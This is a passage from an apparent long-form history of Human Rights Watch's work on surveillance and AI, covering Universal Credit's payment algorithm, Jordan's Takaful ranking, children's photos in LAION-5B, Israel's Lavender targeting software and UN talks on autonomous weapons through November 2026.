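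In an interview that month, which Common Dreams reported, Roth called the United States a "trendsetter" whose surveillance other countries would copy. By 2019 he was saying much the same about China. His basic objection was still that a government does harm by storing everyone's data, whatever it does with the data later.

Roth's keynote essay for the 2015 World Report, *Tyranny's False Comfort*, did not discuss surveillance technology. Its passage on Xinjiang dealt with veils, fasting and unfair trials, since the IJOP did not yet exist. In a separate essay in the same report, Human Rights Watch covered the NSA and its British counterpart and warned that other governments were probably imitating them.

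Roth returned to the subject in 2016, after the November 2015 Paris attacks, with a more practical argument. In Human Rights Watch's *Twin Threats*, he wrote that two oversight bodies with access to secret files had found no case in which the bulk collection of American phone records was essential to stopping a plot. The police had already known about several attackers in Europe but lacked the officers to follow them. He also opposed the FBI's request for "back doors" into encrypted messages, because criminals would find them too.

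The argument about police resources is good but applies only to governments with limited staff. In Xinjiang, the authorities recruited tens of thousands of police officers and sent a million government employees into people's homes.

The next three keynotes were mainly about populist leaders, autocrats and resistance to them. Roth's 2020 essay was entirely about China, and surveillance was part of its opening argument. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, he argued that Beijing used forced DNA collection, big data and AI to engineer a society free of dissent. The rest of the essay was mostly about how China silenced critics abroad, and its remedies were mostly diplomatic, such as common codes of conduct for companies and universities. The report also warned that parts of the surveillance model could spread to countries with weak privacy laws. Its examples included Kyrgyzstan, the Philippines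 and Zimbabwe, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

Roth had planned to release the report in Hong Kong, where huge protests had been going on since June 2019. China had announced sanctions on Human Rights Watch in December, and on January 12, 2020, officials refused him entry. Geng Shuang, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, defended the refusal as China's sovereign right, iNFOnews reported. According to DW's *China poses 'dire' threat to human rights* (2020), the ministry gave Human Rights Watch's support for the protests as the reason.

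Roth presented the report at UN headquarters in New York two days later. A Chinese diplomat in the audience said it was full of "prejudice and fabrications" and ignored the 700 million people China had lifted out of poverty. Roth answered that people had lifted themselves out of poverty once the government let them, and that the Communist Party was "running scared of its own people." Neither the poverty figures nor the sovereign right to turn away a visitor affects whether the claims about surveillance were true.

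The 2021 keynote was about human rights in American policy under the incoming administration (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In his last keynote, *With Autocrats on the Defensive, Can Democrats Rise to the Occasion?*, Roth listed disinformation, surveillance tools, companies that profit from invading privacy, and "the biases of artificial intelligence," and complained that democracies had taken "only baby steps" against them. He gave no examples of biased AI, though his staff had by then spent two years studying how automated systems affected people in democracies.

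### Universal Credit

In September 2020 Human Rights Watch published *Automated Hardship*, a report by its AI researcher Amos Toh on Universal Credit. This British benefit combined six older payments for people who are out of work or on low wages. Toh found that an algorithm could push working people into debt by counting their wages in the wrong month.

The algorithm uses tax records to add up the wages each claimant receives within a fixed monthly assessment period. In 2020 a parent who received help with rent could earn £292 a month before their benefit was reduced. Above that allowance, the benefit fell by 63 pence for each pound of take-home pay.

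Suppose a mother's full benefit is £1,200, her assessment period is the calendar month, and her employer pays her £800 on the first of each month. August 1, 2020, was a Saturday, so the employer would have paid her on Friday, July 31. The algorithm would have counted two months' wages in July and none in August.

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Deduction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | £800 | £320 | £880 |
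| July 2020 | £1,600 | £824 | £376 |
| August 2020 | £0 | £0 | £1,200 |

Over two normal months she would receive £1,760. In July and August she would receive £1,576, although her wages are the same. The £184 difference is 63 percent of the £292 allowance that she could not use in August. Because the benefit arrives about a week after each period ends, she would also have to get through much of August on £376 and wages that had arrived in July.

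People paid every four weeks have a related problem. They receive thirteen paychecks a year, so roughly once a year two fall in the same period and the benefit drops sharply.

In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four single mothers with early paydays, finding it irrational that the government had not fixed the problem. The government changed the rules that November for people paid monthly, but not for those paid weekly or every four weeks. Human Rights Watch wanted the government to shorten assessment periods or average earnings over several months. Averaging would smooth the payments but could delay help for someone who had just lost a job.

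This calculation doesn't require machine learning. The fourth part of Roth and Wang's remedy asked for public audits of "machine-learning tools," but an audit rule limited to those would miss Universal Credit and perhaps much of the IJOP. It would be better to audit any automated system that can deprive someone of money or freedom, however simple its rules are.

### The European draft

The European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021. That November, Human Rights Watch published a critique, also by Toh, of how the law would affect people who depend on benefits. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It would have banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" in ways that led to unjustified treatment. It classed systems that decide who gets benefits as high-risk, so their makers would have had to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight.

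Human Rights Watch thought the ban was too vague. A welfare agency could say its software predicted fraud rather than measuring trustworthiness, even if it used the same records of people's past behavior. The Dutch government had used such a system, SyRI, to search combined government records for possible benefit fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 for violating the right to private life. Human Rights Watch wanted the law to ban any scoring that unduly interfered with rights, including the right to social security.

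It also objected that most duties fell on the companies that made the systems and few on the agencies that used them. This matters because a system can work as its maker intended and still do harm through the policy it carries out, as Universal Credit did. Human Rights Watch called for assessing a system's effect on people's rights throughout its use. The draft instead let the makers of most high-risk systems, including those for welfare, certify their own compliance, which fell well short of the public audits Roth and Wang had proposed two years earlier.

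## Hassan's leadership and what followed, 2022 to 2026

Tirana Hassan became acting director in September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. During her tenure, her staff investigated a welfare algorithm, AI training data and military software. Her known statements on AI are few, and the most substantial is one sentence about Gaza.

### What Hassan wrote and said

Hassan's first keynote essay, for World Report 2023, argued that the world could no longer rely on a small group of mostly Northern governments to defend human rights. A long summary of the essay (Human Rights Watch, 2023) covers Ukraine, Ethiopia, China and climate change but has no passage on technology. It lists detention, torture and forced labor in Xinjiang but does not mention the police data platform at the center of Roth and Wang's *Data Leviathan*.

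Her second essay, *The Human Rights System Is Under Threat*, has more on technology, mostly as a tool of censorship. Hassan wrote that governments were increasingly using online platforms to silence critics. Her most serious example was Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher whom a Saudi court sentenced to death for peaceful posts on X and YouTube. She also described a Turkish law that threatened technology companies with severe penalties if they refused to hand over user data or remove content. New technologies, she said, had made it easier for governments to pursue their critics abroad.

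The essay does not mention AI or autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons about three weeks before the essay appeared, though Hassan may have finished writing by then. She did praise a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, which 83 countries had adopted, including the United States and five of the other seven largest arms exporters. The declaration is a political pledge with no legal force, which probably made it easier for the exporters to accept.

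Amnesty International, her former employer, gave AI a much larger place in its annual report that April. Common Dreams reported that Amnesty warned about the rollout of AI and the power of large technology companies. Its examples included facial recognition in the West Bank and in New York, where police had used it to monitor Black Lives Matter activists. The comparison is a little unfair to Hassan, because Amnesty's report covered the whole organization's work and hers was a single essay. But Human Rights Watch (2023) called the keynote "something of a group effort" that dozens of specialists review, as they had under Roth. The decision to leave out AI therefore reflects the organization's priorities as well as hers.

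In April 2023, Rao (2023) asked Hassan about her priorities in *‘The truth is under attack’*, and she named rising authoritarianism, the climate crisis, armed conflict and disinformation. She mentioned ChatGPT only to joke that a selfie would prove she wasn't it. A month later, Mohammed (2023) wrote in *Human Rights Watch's Hassan on bearing witness and exposing injustice* that the misuse of technology was threatening human rights "like never before," but he did not attribute this assessment to Hassan.

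### Ranking poor households in Jordan

In June 2023 Human Rights Watch published *Automated Neglect*, a study by Amos Toh, who had written the Universal Credit report three years earlier. It examined Takaful, a World Bank-supported program in Jordan that pays cash to poor families. The program could not afford to pay everyone who qualified, so it used an algorithm to decide who was poorest.

Applicants first had to meet basic criteria, such as having an income below the official poverty line. The algorithm then ranked households from poorest to least poor by combining 57 indicators, including household size, electricity and water use, and car ownership. The program worked down the list until the money ran out.

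Officials use these indicators because many poor people work informally and have no payslips. But an indicator that is right on average can be badly wrong about a particular family. A poor family may use a lot of electricity because its house is badly insulated and its refrigerator is old. A car usually suggests some wealth, but Toh found a family in a poor southern village that needed one to fetch water and firewood and sometimes couldn't pay for the fuel.

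The algorithm also carried over discrimination from Jordanian law. A Jordanian woman married to a foreigner cannot pass her citizenship to her children, and the program did not count noncitizens as members of the household. Her family therefore appeared smaller and less needy than an otherwise identical family with a Jordanian father. The discrimination came from the rule about whom to count, so more accurate statistics would not have fixed it.

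The World Bank defended targeting as a cost-effective way to help the poorest when money is short. Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to move toward universal payments, which require no ranking. The Bank's argument is stronger than Human Rights Watch allowed. If a program can afford 100 dinars a month for one household in ten, the same budget would give every household only 10 dinars. Without much more tax revenue or foreign aid, universal payments would therefore mean much smaller benefits for the poorest.

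The case also fits Roth's old warning that an accused party with respectable arguments will usually escape shaming. The citizenship rule is much harder to defend than the choice to target aid, and Jordan could change that rule without abandoning the ranking.

### Children's photos

In 2024, Hye Jung Han, a researcher on children's rights and technology, found a clearer violation in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images and captions that companies had used to train image generators. LAION, a German nonprofit, had built it by collecting links from the internet.

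Han found links to 170 identifiable photos of children from Brazil and, in a second study, 190 from Australia. Some came from family blogs or from videos that their owners had hidden from search results. One photo showed two small boys in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth.

Han had reviewed fewer than 5,850 images, less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, so the full number of children is almost certainly far higher. Nobody can calculate it from her sample, because she looked for photos of children rather than choosing images at random.

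Human Rights Watch was concerned about privacy, because parents who post a birthday photo for relatives have not agreed to let companies train software on it. It was also concerned that people could use the resulting tools to make fake sexual images of children. The privacy argument is stronger. Removing the photos from a dataset would do little to prevent fake images, because someone who wants to make one of a classmate can usually upload a photo from social media, whether or not the training data included that child.

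LAION agreed to remove the links Han had found, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photos off the internet. Removing a link has no effect on models companies have already trained. Human Rights Watch therefore asked governments to ban the collection of children's personal data for AI training, so that families would not have to search for each photo.

### Scoring suspects in Gaza

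In September 2024 Human Rights Watch analyzed four digital tools that the Israeli military was reportedly using in Gaza. One tracked phones to estimate how many people had left an area after an evacuation order. Another, called the Gospel, listed buildings to attack, and a third, Where's Daddy?, signaled when a suspect had reached a particular place, such as his home.

The fourth, Lavender, scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Software of this kind starts with people the military already believes are fighters and finds features they share, such as their contacts or how often they change phones. It then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble that group. Officers set the score at which they treat someone as a suspected militant.

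The legal objection is that resembling a fighter doesn't make someone a fighter. A militant's brother, his doctor and the man who repairs his phone may all share his contacts. The laws of war protect them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Roth had raised the same objection to American "signature" strikes in 2013. Lavender reportedly assessed most of Gaza's population for such resemblance.

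*+972 Magazine*, which first described Lavender in April 2024, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told the magazine that a check had found errors in about one case in ten, and that some officers spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. If the total and the error rate are both right, the list could have included about 3,700 people by mistake.

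The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch could not inspect the software, so it relied on press reports and material the military had published. Its legal argument is persuasive if the officers described the system accurately, but its analysis could not show which strikes, if any, resulted from a high score.

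Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves and carries out each attack. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons might therefore not apply to it, even though 20 seconds of review is hardly enough for the meaningful human control that campaigners demand.

Four months after the analysis, Hassan published her last keynote, in Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025*. In the passage on Gaza, she wrote that the use of surveillance technologies, AI and other digital tools on the battlefield risked further harm to civilians, and that it "raises more questions about accountability for governments and tech companies involved." The essay does not discuss autonomous weapons, and its only other substantial reference to technology concerns China's surveillance of its critics abroad. Human Rights Watch did not mention AI in the press release about the essay.

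### The technology staff

Human Rights Watch hired its senior AI researcher, Anna Bacciarelli, in 2022, the year Hassan took over. Bacciarelli had started Amnesty's AI research program in 2016. She began as a program manager in the Technology and Human Rights Division and now works in the Technology, Rights & Investigations division, according to Human Rights Watch's *Anna Bacciarelli*. She leads AI research across the organization.

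In *Pandora's Box*, a May 2023 staff interview (Aufiero, 2023), Bacciarelli discussed human rights questions about ChatGPT, including where companies get their data and who makes that choice. Han's findings a year later partly answered these questions.

Bacciarelli's colleagues worked in different parts of the organization. Han specialized in children's rights, while the arms division handled autonomous weapons. This let people study how AI affected subjects they already knew, but it makes the organization's total effort on AI hard to measure. Human Rights Watch doesn't appear to publish a separate budget for AI, so its reports are the best available evidence of its priorities. They suggest a steady interest in harm that AI was already doing to identifiable groups of people.

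### New directors, and Roth after leaving

Federico Borello led the organization from Hassan's departure in February 2025 until Philippe Bolopion's arrival late that year. Bolopion had begun his career as a journalist covering the UN, then worked at Human Rights Watch for many years. In Devex's *Human Rights Watch’s new chief returns to steady ship*, he described "a perfect storm for the human rights movement" and said the organization had to return to its core mission. In February 2026 he told Euronews that the Trump administration was turning against "the entire ecosystem of human rights."

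Roth has said little about AI since he left. His clearest known remark, to Foreign Policy In Focus, was that AI and bots had made it harder to shame governments. The remark concerns AI as a source of propaganda, whereas his last keynote mentioned its biases.

Neither Roth nor Hassan appears to have taken a public position on the risks from the most advanced AI systems, such as the risk that people lose control of them. The subject was prominent by May 2023, two months after Hassan became full director, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

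This may be partly because Human Rights Watch investigates abuses that have already happened, while these risks lie mostly in the future. But the organization had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, before anyone had built the weapons it feared, so it was evidently willing to act on a forecast about a familiar subject like the laws of war.

### A majority for a treaty

The campaign against autonomous weapons had meanwhile moved part of its effort to the UN General Assembly, where no single government can block a vote. In December 2023, the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to four, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In his report the following August, he urged states to agree on a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch responded that states would need a new forum to meet that deadline.

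The Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to three. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025.

Bonnie Docherty prepared a new report for that meeting, and Human Rights Watch published it with Harvard's clinic in April 2025. She assessed the weapons against six principles of human rights law: the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, along with human dignity and non-discrimination. Common Dreams reported her conclusion that the weapons might be incompatible with some of these principles.

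Like *Shaking the Foundations* in 2014, the report covered policing as well as war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, a much stricter rule than the one for soldiers. An officer facing an angry man with a knife can talk to him, step back or wait for help. Docherty doubted that a machine could make such judgments. She also argued that developing and using the weapons would probably require mass surveillance, since they need data to recognize their targets. Under Roth, Human Rights Watch had mostly treated autonomous weapons and surveillance as separate subjects.

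Another reason to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW is that police might use these weapons. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a treaty negotiated there might not stop a government from using them against protesters.

Support remained high in later votes, although the United States, which had backed the first two resolutions, voted against the third in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the October 2026 resolution received 163 votes, more than the 130 countries that the campaign counts as supporters of a binding treaty. Voting for more discussion is easy, and some of the extra votes presumably came from governments that want to avoid a commitment.

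### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW talks had continued under a November 2023 mandate, in which states agreed to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. On September 1, 2026, at the last round of expert talks, Docherty called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

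Four days later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The United States and Russia had weakened the text considerably. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. It wanted the CCW's review conference in November to begin them.

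The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) quoted the campaign's director as saying that about a dozen countries, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed a binding treaty.

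A clear majority initially supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording then changed over the final days:

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
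| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate | An instrument |

Russia rejected the word "negotiate," and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The verb probably matters less than the argument over it suggests, because in 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The more serious losses were the word "protocol," which would have settled the legal status of the result, and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

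The outcome is still slightly better than the old mandate, because states now have to work on an instrument rather than just its elements. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported a target date of 2028. But any agreement will again require consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block it. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue one elsewhere.

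They could do so through the General Assembly or, as with landmines, at a conference of willing states. A treaty made either way would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel, and it would come too late to follow Steve Goose's precedent, the early ban on blinding lasers. By November 2026, Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) was describing the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. Many of those drones still have human pilots, but armies have a strong reason to remove the pilots because one of the main defenses against drones is jamming their radio link.
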